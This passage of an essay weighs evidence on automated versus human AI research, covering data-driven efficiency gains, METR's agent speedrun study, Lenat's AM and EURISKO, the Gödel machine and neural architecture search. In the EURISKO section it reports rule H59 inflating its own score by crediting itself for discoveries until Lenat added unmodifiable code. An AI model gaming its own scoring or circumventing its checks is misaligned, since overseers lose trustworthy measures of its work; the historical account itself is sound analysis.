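Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed dataset, so their experiments could not detect the benefit of better training data. Ho thinks better data explains much of the efficiency gain that the experiments left unexplained. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large.

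Ho relies on Beren Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3, a Chinese model, has almost the same architecture and training procedure as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes to its data. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it close to what the benchmarks test. Companies also pay experts to write examples, and two of the firms that organise this work, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion. Millidge offers this explanation as a judgement from experience and suggests testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether design or data makes the bigger difference.

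A year later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han ran a version of that experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public dataset. They trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For runs of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold gain you would get by multiplying the separate gains.

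The result may not carry over to the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb it and may do better with more data, even if its quality is lower. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they let developers train very large models without training breaking down, a benefit that a test on small models can't measure.

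Gundlach is more sceptical about the contribution of data. Karpathy matched GPT-2 with far less text, but partly by showing the model each passage once instead of many times and by better matching the amount of text to the model's size. Gundlach guesses that text quality contributed only a two- to fourfold gain. Newer datasets may also look better than they are because they resemble the tests more closely.

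Whether people or AI improved the data matters for the comparison with self-improvement. The datasets that Patel and Han used were mostly selections from the same collection of web pages, so their 12-fold figure is little evidence about models learning from their own output. AI did help with some of the selection, though, since the makers of recent datasets train a small model to recognise useful text and use it to filter the web.

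### Who found the improvements

People, not automated searches, came up with all the largest improvements in these studies, though computers ran the trials. Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. A DeepMind team corrected the balance between model size and training data by training hundreds of models and fitting curves to the results. People also devised mixture of experts, in which a network uses only a few of its parts for each word to save computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its gain at about twofold.

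The NanoGPT speedrun is documented in more detail, because contestants publish the code for every improvement. Between May 2024 and March 2026, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. One improvement was an optimizer, Muon, that developers of large models such as Kimi K2 later adopted. Four records, all since late 2025, are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but added that they look much like recent human contributions and that four are too few to compare. In one case the agent noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, an error that people had missed for months.

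In a study published in July, METR (2026) had six models work on the speedrun on their own, starting from the 78th record, and spent up to $10,000 on each. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The two strongest cut the training time by about 1.5% (Opus 4.8) and 1% (GPT-5.5), as much as one or two typical human contributions. METR estimates that people achieve a 1% improvement for about $2,500 of labour, so for sums beyond a few thousand dollars, paying a person was still cheaper. The study does not establish how much people gain from working with an agent.

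This record fits both the lag view and the threshold view, which agree that self-improving methods did little for mainstream progress before 2025. It fits less well with a strong version of the absorption view, which holds that machines had been supplying a large share of the better methods all along. But nearly all the evidence concerns pre-training. Machine-made data matters more in post-training, where nobody outside the companies has good figures.

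### Converting gains into months

It helps to express a gain in efficiency as the time that ordinary progress would have taken to produce it. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it has grown by *g* to the power *t*. A gain of size *G* is therefore worth the value of *t* at which *g* to the power *t* equals *G*. Taking logarithms and multiplying by 12 gives:

months of progress = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth factor)

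At threefold growth, a doubling of efficiency is worth 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or 7.6 months.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Value of a 1% gain | Value of a twofold gain | Value of a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 9 days | 20.5 months | 41 months |
| 2.5-fold (frontier pre-training) | 4 days | 9.1 months | 18 months |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3 days | 7.6 months | 15 months |
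| 10-fold (Ho's guess for all of development) | 1.6 days | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

Threefold a year is a reasonable default rate for comparing one discovery with another. At that rate, METR's two strongest agents each found three to five days' worth of progress, counting the time they saved as compute saved. The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons, because the same twofold gain is worth 3.6 months of progress or 20.5 months, depending on which row's rate is used.

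The formula also leaves out the growth of training compute. If better algorithms alone raise effective compute threefold a year, people would take 7.6 months to find improvements worth a doubling. But if effective compute is growing 15-fold a year once training compute is included, a doubling brings any given level of capability forward by only 3.1 months.

Another common mistake is to treat a gain on one part of the work as a gain on the whole. Suppose an automated search makes one operation 25% faster, and that operation takes up 5% of a training run. It now takes 4% of the original time, so the whole run is 1% shorter, which is equivalent to about three days of mainstream progress. Treating the whole run as 25% faster would give more than two months.

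Gains measured separately can't simply be added together. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the individual savings would sum to 34 months of progress at threefold growth, but the combined saving was worth 23 months. A change that halves the compute needed for a small model may save nothing on a large one, or much more than half.

If an automated search doubles efficiency once, developers move 7.6 months ahead and then continue at the old rate. To raise efficiency growth from threefold to sixfold a year, the search would have to find another doubling every year, on top of everything that people find. If people would have made the same discovery a month later anyway, the search has saved only that month.

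## Why did the early self-modifying programs stall?

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then finishing a doctorate at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that proposed new mathematical concepts. AM eventually stalled, which Lenat blamed on its inability to change its own rules, so he gave his next program, EURISKO, that ability. People arguing about early self-improving AI usually cite these two programs, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and some ambitious plans from about 2000.

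### How AM found the prime numbers

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb. Each concept was like a form with 25 blanks, including ones for its definition, examples, generalisations and "worth" (a number up to 1,000). Most of the blanks started empty, and AM only filled them in. It had no concept of number and no notion of proof.

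AM kept a list of tasks, such as "fill in examples of equality", ordered by score. It took the top task, gathered the rules that might help, and ran them. A rule could fill in a blank, create a new concept, or add another task to the list with a reason for doing it.

One of these rules dealt with tests that almost nothing passes. In Lenat's illustration, AM compares 244 random pairs of lists and finds only two pairs that are equal. Because successes are rare, the rule adds a task to look for a looser version of equality. It rates the reason for this task at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363. By loosening equality, AM arrived at "has the same length as", and from there at something equivalent to the natural numbers.

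A task could have several reasons behind it. AM combined them like this:

score = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

Each *R* is the rating of one reason, and *A*, *F* and *C* are the worths of the action, the blank and the concept. The first factor could not go above 1. Lenat calculates the score for the task of checking the examples of prime numbers. Its four reasons are rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, so the first factor is 0.648. The action is worth 100, the blank 700 and the concept 800, so the second factor is 630. The score is therefore 408, which also gave the task about 41 seconds of processor time.

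Lenat admitted that the formula for ranking tasks was an ad hoc guess, and the ranking mattered less than one might expect. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes an experiment in which AM alternated between the top-ranked task and one chosen at random. This slowed AM only by half, but to a person watching, it no longer looked at all like a rational researcher.

The same article prints part of a run in which AM reached the primes. AM had worked out the divisors of 26 numbers, and a rule for examining extreme cases led it to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, one with a single divisor (the number 1), 24 with two and 11 with three. The numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM raised the worth of both concepts, and the user renamed the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

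In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 concepts, roughly half of them already well known to mathematicians. It conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). Then it slowed down as its concepts moved further from the ones Lenat had written the rules for. AM was soon using rules about objects in general to investigate numbers. Lenat concluded that a program of this kind had to discover new rules as well as new concepts.

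### Rules that act on rules

EURISKO stored its rules in the same form as its concepts, so any rule that could examine or generalise a concept could do the same to another rule or to itself.

Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that early attempts at getting a program to modify its own rules went terribly. Each rule consisted of two blocks of code, a condition and an action, some of them over a page long. Small changes to these blocks nearly always produced rubbish. Over about six years, Lenat broke the blocks up into dozens of more specific slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three. EURISKO's changes started to yield a good proportion of useful rules only after that.

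In one example, a EURISKO rule labelled H12 had succeeded many times. Another rule was to try generalising any operation with a good record, and H12 was itself an operation, so EURISKO added "generalise H12" to its list of tasks. H12's preliminary condition was a set of tests joined by AND, and EURISKO made a copy that joined them with OR. The copy therefore came up for consideration whenever a situation passed any one of the tests, instead of only when it passed them all.

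The copy came up far more often than the original but was no more often useful, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several new rules that would each have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a rule's condition, another was never to generalise that part of a rule at all, and a third was never to change the main connective anywhere. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and recorded how well they worked. The first survived, along with a variant of the second.

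This is a tiny but real case of a program changing how it changes itself. It is unclear whether it meets Sunehag's criterion for recursive gain, because Lenat did not publish measurements of how much work later improvements took with and without the new rules.

Lenat had also hoped that EURISKO would rewrite its control code, which chose topics and tasks. Every attempt produced bugs, which Lenat attributed to the program's limited knowledge of programming. It did better with small substitutions. It found that one of the two equality tests in Lisp, the language underlying both AM and EURISKO, was faster than the other, and swapped it into parts of its own code. A few of these swaps were improvements, but most were errors.

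A different problem came from H59, a rule EURISKO created whose worth soon climbed to almost the maximum of 999. Lenat could not see why at first. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the rules could alter any safeguard written in the same code. He eventually solved the problem by adding a small section of code that EURISKO could not modify. EURISKO also once created a rule to delete all machine-written rules, and that rule was itself among the first to be deleted.

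### What EURISKO achieved

EURISKO's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a space-combat wargame from the tabletop role-playing game Traveller. In the tournaments Lenat entered, each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet, subject to more than 100 pages of rules. The battles needed little skill, so the better design usually won.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and tried to extract a design rule from each result. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 slow, heavily armoured ships, most of them covered in small missile launchers. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and five of the opponent's 20, and a few exchanges later the opponent had no ships left. EURISKO's fleet won the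 national championship in 1981, though nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

The organisers then changed the rules to remove what EURISKO had exploited. EURISKO won again in 1982 with nearly the opposite fleet, mostly very fast ships with no armour. Some of what it had learned still applied, including a rule that the best design in this game is usually almost, but not quite, extreme. This is decent evidence that the program had learned something more general than one good fleet.

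About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results, deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded promising ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that "neither party could have won alone". EURISKO came up with all the unusual designs. The 60/40 split is Lenat's own estimate, and there was no unsupervised run of EURISKO to compare it with.

The discoveries were also loopholes rather than insights into naval warfare. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought the program did well in Traveller because few people had explored the game thoroughly and a computer could simulate it.

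EURISKO's results in other subjects support that explanation. The design of three-dimensional computer chips was then a new field. After a Stanford expert advised Lenat to have the program work at a higher level of description, it found a compact device that performed two logical operations at once. In elementary mathematics, which people have studied for millennia, it ran for 500 hours and produced about 200 concepts that Lenat agreed were interesting. Eleven were worthwhile new rules, but none was a powerful rule for doing mathematics.

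### Competing explanations

Lenat's diagnosis of AM changed as EURISKO developed. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) argues that AM had benefited from the way it represented its concepts. AM stored each definition as a short Lisp program, and Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small random change to a definition often gave another sensible piece of mathematics. For instance, the definition of "a set of sets" checks that something is a set and that every member of it is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives "a list of lists", which also makes sense.

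The advantage fades as definitions get longer, and AM's grew from a couple of lines to half a page. If definitions were strings drawn from ten symbols, there would be 1,000 possible definitions of three symbols but a trillion of 12, and a program making blind changes would be much less likely to hit on a good one among the longer strings. Good rules of thumb were even harder to find this way, because they were long from the start and have no special relationship to Lisp. EURISKO worked only once Lenat had designed a language in which short expressions made useful rules.

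On this account, the programs' progress depended on a language that a person had designed, which fits the lag view. EURISKO could extend its language a little, adding about one new kind of slot for every seven rules it discovered, but Lenat never showed that it could do this fast enough to keep improving.

In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase, who was at MIT and had rebuilt parts of both programs, identified a more specific fault. He looked at how AM got from lists to numbers. A rule took the idea of lists having the same length and converted every list to a standard form by replacing each item with the letter T, so any list of three items became T, T, T. Lenat saw that these strings behaved like numbers and named them "Numbers".

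To AM, however, they were only strings of Ts. The rule could recognise just a few kinds of difference between lists, and a string of identical letters gave it nothing more to work on, so the rule never made another discovery. Haase argued that a discovery program can continue only if the concepts it produces are suitable inputs for the process that produced them, and that AM's most important step broke this cycle. The naming also makes it harder to tell how much of the discovery of numbers to credit to AM.

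Ritchie and Hanna (1984) centred their critique, *AM*, on doubts of that kind. They found the program's performance impressive but its techniques obscure. In their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted in a book on the foundations of AI, they complain about researchers who build a large program, show one or two striking printouts and attach a theory that may not match what the code does. Lenat conceded some of this. For example, the thesis listed 243 separate rules, but the code combined many of them, leaving about 150, some very large. Lenat maintained that the control structure was just as the thesis described it.

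In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that nobody had run the experiments that would show why AM worked. By then Lenat had given three explanations in turn: the rules of thumb, the representation, and a lack of general knowledge. Dietterich suspected all three were wrong, and that AM's ways of combining concepts simply generated a lot of interesting mathematics. If so, a program with no rules of thumb should do nearly as well by trying every combination. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already produced some evidence for this with a program that combined operations by brute force and found addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms.

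Shen's result weakens the claim that AM succeeded because of its rules. It is weaker evidence about the stall, since a region rich in easy discoveries could be followed by one with hardly any, where rules of thumb might become essential.

### Cyc and the argument of 2008

Lenat eventually concluded that the programs stalled because they lacked knowledge. In a 1987 paper that Dietterich quotes, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that such programs needed "a massive fraction of consensus reality" before they started. They meant the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. A program without such knowledge has few analogies to draw on and can tell a promising idea from a silly one only by laboriously testing both.

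Lenat had already begun to act on this. In 1984 he started Cyc, an enormous collection of common-sense facts and rules, which people at first entered by hand in a logical language. He worked on it until his death in 2023 and hoped eventually to connect it to EURISKO's discovery methods. Cyc had commercial uses, but it never achieved the self-sustaining learning that was supposed to follow once it contained enough knowledge.

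Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from this history in their 2008 debate about whether AI might suddenly race ahead. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving program yet built, and thought it stalled because each improvement led to too few others. It changed its rules by mutation and simple procedures. Because it had no insight into why a rule worked, it could not skip most of the bad changes. On this reading, we can infer little from the stall about an AI that has such insight.

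Hanson replied by defending Cyc and endorsed Lenat's own conclusion that researchers overrate clever designs and that AI learns slowly mainly because it knows so little. If that is right, AI should improve as many people gradually add to a shared stock of knowledge, and no single program is likely to leap far ahead by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky objected that sentences stored in a database, even in a logical language, aren't knowledge, because the program can't do with them what a person who understands them can.

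Large language models are useful in large part because they contain so much knowledge, which is consistent with Hanson's argument. But they acquired that knowledge by training on text, with little use of hand-entered facts, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about Cyc. Neither point establishes what happens when a system with that much knowledge works on its own design.

### The Gödel machine

EURISKO changed a rule and then checked whether the change helped. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, must prove that a change will help before making it.

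The machine runs two processes side by side. One deals with the outside world and collects rewards. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, the cost of each operation, what is known about the environment, and the machine's goal, which is to make its expected utility as high as possible. Expected utility is the total future reward averaged over the possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more. The machine replaces its current program with a new one when it has proved that

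expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to run the current program and to search

Suppose the machine has an hour left and earns one point a minute, and a rewrite would take a minute to install and then double its earnings. Switching is worth 59 × 2 = 118 points, and carrying on is worth 60 unless the search finds a better rewrite in the meantime. The value of carrying on includes that possibility, so the machine will not accept a small gain if it can show that waiting is worth more. By the same rule, it may even rewrite the part of itself that searches for proofs.

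The proof would be hard even though the arithmetic in the example is trivial, because the machine would have to derive from its axioms that the new code contains no error that matters and would double its earnings. Searching for such proofs quickly becomes hopeless. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10³⁰ sequences of 30 steps, and checking a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years. A clever search would skip nearly all of these, but proofs about real software can run to thousands of steps.

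Better theorem-provers would help a Gödel machine search for proofs, but they wouldn't supply the axioms those proofs need. Most improvements in machine learning depend on facts about data that nobody knows how to write down as axioms. Researchers adopted the Transformer because it did better in experiments, and no one has a proof that it must predict human writing better than an LSTM. A Gödel machine could not have adopted it without starting from assumptions about language strong enough to prove that the change was an improvement. Even in principle, the machine may have to ignore some changes that are improvements, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

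Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink discussed ways of implementing the Gödel machine in 2011, but nobody has built a full version, so it provides no evidence of how far self-rewriting goes in practice. It does show how hard certainty is to achieve, and a recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, drops the requirement for proof and tests its rewrites instead.

### The seed AI plans

Around 2000, Yudkowsky hoped to build a seed AI that would avoid EURISKO's weakness. He helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that year to create it, and wrote long documents about how its mind might be organised. The institute also sponsored Flare, a programming language meant to make code easier for an AI to inspect and modify.

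Flare was never finished, and the institute never built a seed AI. Yudkowsky came to think it was more urgent to work out how to give such a system goals that would stay safe as it changed itself, and the institute moved towards theory. Under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it studied problems including how a system could prove that a smarter successor was trustworthy, a question closely related to the Gödel machine. Because no seed AI ever ran, the plans did not test self-improvement, though people sometimes count them among its failures. They are better evidence that in 2000 nobody knew how to write a program that understood programs.

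### Method, computing power or knowledge?

EURISKO had very little computing power. If its machine carried out a million operations a second, it performed about five trillion in 1,300 hours. Training Grok 4 took roughly 100 trillion times as many. The two kinds of operation aren't really comparable, but the gap would be huge however they were counted.

More computing power alone would probably not have been enough, though. In the example with ten symbols, a computer 1,000 times as fast can search definitions only three symbols longer. Faster machines would have helped most where good ideas were plentiful, as in AM's early mathematics, but these programs stalled where good ideas became rare.

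Lack of knowledge explains more of the record. EURISKO could tune a fleet because it had concepts for every weapon and a simulator to correct its mistakes, but it broke its own control code because it knew so little about programming. The threshold view relies heavily on this contrast, but the explanation is still only an interpretation, since Lenat never gave the same program more knowledge and measured how much longer it kept improving.

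H59 resulted from a flaw in the method that more knowledge might not have fixed. A program that can edit its own scoring may raise its score without getting better at anything, and a more capable program might find subtler ways to do so. Lenat dealt with this by preventing EURISKO from changing some of its code and by checking the results every morning, so to that extent its self-improvement depended on checks it could not modify.

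Some of these questions could now be tested with modest resources. Programmers found the source code of AM and EURISKO in public archives in 2023 and had EURISKO running again the next year. They could run it for far longer than Lenat did, without anyone weeding out bad rules, or replace its mutation rules with a language model that proposes the changes.

Mainstream AI had its own troubles in these years. Much of the field in the 1980s was building expert systems, which also relied on hand-written rules and took a lot of work to extend. In 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a neural network's weights, and by the late 1990s banks were using such networks to read handwritten cheques. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. People designed these systems, and none of them rewrote its own methods. They were useful but improved slowly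 by later standards. There was not yet much scaling for EURISKO to fall behind when it stalled, because the rapid growth in training compute that made scaling so successful came long after Lenat had given up on EURISKO for Cyc.

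## Does automated design beat human design in a fair comparison?

By the 2010s, automated design no longer depended on hand-written rules like EURISKO's. In March 2018 Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, suggested in a conference talk that Google might one day replace machine-learning expertise with 100 times as much computing power. His only example was neural architecture search.

The computer scientist Clune (2019) made a broader prediction in *AI-GAs*. An AI-GA, or AI-generating algorithm, starts out unintelligent and learns by itself how to produce general AI, meaning AI at least as smart as people. Clune thought this approach was more likely to produce general AI first than the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one at a time and then work out how to combine them. But he had "high uncertainty" about this and thought either approach could succeed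 first.

Clune's plan has three pillars: searching for architectures, learning the learning algorithms themselves, and automatically generating the environments and data that an AI learns from. He considered the third pillar the hardest and least studied.

Clune's main argument for automated design was historical. Like Sutton, he pointed to computer vision, where learned systems had replaced hand-designed ones, and he expected the same to happen to the learning methods themselves. He also argued that an AI-GA could use as much computing power as anyone could supply, whereas the manual approach would end with a huge team trying to combine dozens or hundreds of parts. Finally, he noted that evolution had produced human minds without a designer. This shows only that the approach can work, since evolution used what he called "unfathomable amounts of computation".

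Clune also expected hand-designed systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term, so their lead today is consistent with his prediction. He was more definite about the first pillar, where he thought search would replace hand design "in the years and decades to come".

In a fair comparison, the design found by search and the human design get the same training, and the resources used in the search are counted. The search should also beat random choice from the same set of options, because otherwise most of the credit belongs to whoever chose the options.

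### How architecture search works

An architecture search needs a search space (the designs it can choose from), a search rule (how it picks the next one) and a way of scoring each design. Zoph and Le (2016) made the method famous with the system in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs that a network must sort into ten classes.

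The search space consisted of networks built from convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. For each layer, the search could choose a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a width from the same list, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That gives 64 versions of each layer and about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, before counting the choice of which earlier layers feed into which later ones.

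The search rule was a second neural network, called the controller, which wrote out a design one choice at a time. It drew each choice at random, using probabilities that depended on its own weights. After each batch of designs, the computer adjusted those weights roughly like this:

change in the controller's weights ∝ (*R* − *b*) × gradient of log P(design)

Here *R* is the reward a design earned, *b* is a running average of recent rewards, and P(design) is the probability that the controller would produce that design. If recent rewards average 0.70 and a new design earns 0.75, all its choices become slightly more likely, whereas a reward of 0.65 would make them less likely. Any bad choices in a good design also become more likely, so the controller needs thousands of trials to learn which choices mattered.

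Zoph and Le scored each design by training it from scratch for 50 passes through 45,000 images, then testing it on 5,000 others. They used the cube of its accuracy as the reward, which widens the differences in reward between good networks.

They ran 800 of these trials at once, on 800 chips, and trained 12,800 networks. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), puts the time at two weeks, which is about 31 years for one chip. At an illustrative dollar per chip-hour, that would cost about $270,000.

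The best network found by the search misclassified 3.65% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. DenseNet, a human-designed network of a similar kind, misclassified 3.74%, or nine more images. A newer DenseNet did better than both, at 3.46%, using a technique for reducing the number of weights that the search space did not include.

People had also helped design the winning network. Zoph and Le decided where it should shrink the image, had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers instead of 39 separate layers, and added 40 filters to every layer after the search. The extra filters helped reduce the error from 4.47% to 3.65%. Still, a program that started with no examples of good networks had come close to the best that specialists had managed after years of work on the same benchmark, which is why the result attracted so much attention.

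### Searching against chance

Two later methods, both from 2018, cut the computation needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days to a handful (a GPU-day is one AI chip running for a day). ENAS trained one large network containing all the candidates, which shared weights, so the search did not have to train each one from scratch. DARTS blended the options together and used ordinary training to work out how much of each to keep.

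But few researchers had checked that the clever search rules beat luck. According to Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, the creators of ENAS had compared it with one randomly chosen design, and the creators of DARTS had used at most 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a proper budget. In one version they started training hundreds of random designs and stopped the worst ones early. In another they combined random choice with ENAS-style shared weights. These are some of the figures they collected for CIFAR-10:

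| Network | How the design was chosen | Average error | Weights (millions) | Search cost (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | By people | 2.56% | 26.2 | – |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolutionary search | 2.55% | 2.8 | 3,150 |
| DARTS | Gradient-based search | 2.76% | 3.3 | 5 |
| Random, shared weights | Random search | 2.85% | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| Random, early stopping | Random search | 3.03% | 2.2 | 9 |

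The table omits ENAS because the ENAS paper reports only a best result, 2.89%. The best run of random search with early stopping reached 2.85%, so on this measure random search did as well as ENAS, a leading method. DARTS was slightly better than random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, random search with shared weights beat DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the next word better. But when Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search with different random numbers, they got 56.5, so the ranking could easily have been reversed.

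People did better than any of these searches on Penn Treebank. In 2016, Zoph and Le used their controller to design a replacement for the LSTM, the main type of network for text before the Transformer, and beat the best earlier model by 3.6 points of perplexity. With 25 million weights, their design scored 64.0. By the time of Li and Talwalkar's study, people had brought an ordinary LSTM of about the same size down to 57.3 by training it better, and to 54.4 by also changing its output layer.

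Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, compared the networks found by each of eight search methods with the average of eight random designs from that method's own search space, all trained in the same way. This test is easier to pass than Li and Talwalkar's comparison with random search, because random search keeps the best of its random designs.

On CIFAR-10, the best method beat the average random design by 0.69 percentage points, and one method did worse than that average. Results varied more on four other image datasets. On CIFAR-100, one method improved accuracy by 2.9% relative to the random designs, and another reduced it by 3.4%.

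The researchers then skipped the search and trained eight random designs with different training recipes. Training for longer, distorting the images and widening the networks raised accuracy by more than three percentage points. With the full recipe, the best random design reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record.

The explanation seems to be that people had already filled the search space with good options, which left little room for a search to improve on them. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from DARTS's search space, and their accuracy ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%. Training the same design from different random starting weights could change its accuracy by as much as 0.39 percentage points.

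This supports the lag view's claim that automated methods mostly use up what their designers put into the framework. Searching could still be useful in a wider space, where random choice would do much worse because there would be many more bad designs. Zoph and Le's controller beat random search in their own language experiment. But a wide space takes more trials to explore, and these results were for small networks that a single chip could train.

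### Which designs lasted?

The best searched networks were real achievements. AmoebaNet matched Shake-Shake with about a ninth of the weights. Clune reported in 2019 that evolutionary search held the records on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark on which many researchers had spent years trying to improve results. ProxylessNAS, another searched network, has the lowest CIFAR-10 error that Li and Talwalkar list, 2.08%, though its search started from a human-designed network. Engineers also widely used Google's 2019 EfficientNet, which combined a small searched network with a human-designed rule for enlarging it.

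For the largest image models, however, researchers soon turned to versions of the Transformer, which people had designed for text. Automated search did not produce a comparable change of architecture. Google researchers tried to improve the Transformer by evolution, starting with the original and mutating it, and called the result the Evolved Transformer.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) retested the Evolved Transformer among dozens of other variants, using the same code, data and settings for each. Its loss was 1.863, slightly worse than the plain Transformer's 1.838. It needed 11% fewer operations but ran more slowly. It scored two points higher on a set of language-understanding tests but seven points lower on summarising news articles.

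Most of the human-designed changes failed too. The ones that helped were mainly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that came from the codebase Narang and colleagues used for the tests. One failed machine-made design is therefore weak evidence that machines are worse designers than people. Human researchers have made many more attempts, and they remember the few that worked.

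Nearly every open language model contains one component found by automated search, an activation function called Swish. Activation functions transform the output of each unit in a network. The traditional one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In 2017 an automated search at Google picked out Swish as a smooth alternative, although two researchers had described its simplest form the year before. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models all use SwiGLU, which combines Swish with a human-designed gate that lets one set of numbers control how much of another gets through.

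In the retest, Swish alone raised the loss slightly, from 1.838 to 1.847. SwiGLU, which combines Swish with a gate, lowered it to 1.789, but the same gate with GeLU, a human-designed activation function, lowered it to 1.792. Choosing the machine-designed Swish over GeLU therefore accounted for 0.003 of the 0.049 improvement.

A later search at Google did better. In *Primer*, David So and colleagues (2021) attribute most of the gains to two of the changes the search found. The first squares the output of ReLU, so an input of 3 gives 9 while −2 still gives 0. The second blends information from neighbouring words inside the Transformer's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to each other.

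In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested squared ReLU and 18 other changes to a modern Transformer that already had SwiGLU. Squared ReLU raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 48.8% in a model with 1.2 billion weights, and from 49.9% to 50.8% in one with 3 billion. The gain in the smaller model is too small to rule out luck, since testing 19 useless changes at the usual standard of evidence gives about a 62% chance that at least one will appear to work. Only two changes, both designed by people, passed the study's stricter standard, and training with one of them broke down at the larger size.

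There is decent evidence that squared ReLU is useful, but no proof that its effect is large. Nvidia used it in Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion weights, so it can at least work at that scale. It is also simple enough for a person to write in one line of code.

Automated search is harder with very large models because each trial takes so much compute. If each of Zoph and Le's 12,800 trials had used just 1% of the compute needed to train the final model, the search would have used 128 times as much compute as that training. A search for language model designs therefore has to test them on much smaller models, and the ranking may change with size. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the ranking of the seven most promising changes at 1.2 billion weights did not help predict their ranking at 3 billion, though seven single runs are too few to establish much.

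Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain in pre-training efficiency came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. A search using tiny models is likely to undervalue such changes. People also test their ideas on small models, but they can use theory or experience to guess which ideas will keep working at larger scale.

Computing power has grown by far more than Dean's hundredfold, but developers used the increase mainly for larger models. They had good reason to prefer one much bigger network of a design that already worked over thousands of trial networks. Proponents of the threshold view would add that these searches proposed changes almost blindly, and that a language model such as the one in AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, can make better guesses.

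### Optimizers found by search

An optimizer is easier to search for than a whole architecture, because it can be a few lines of arithmetic that work on models of any size. Most developers have used Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the recent gradients (which indicate how the weight should move) and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which keeps weights with large, erratic gradients from changing sharply.

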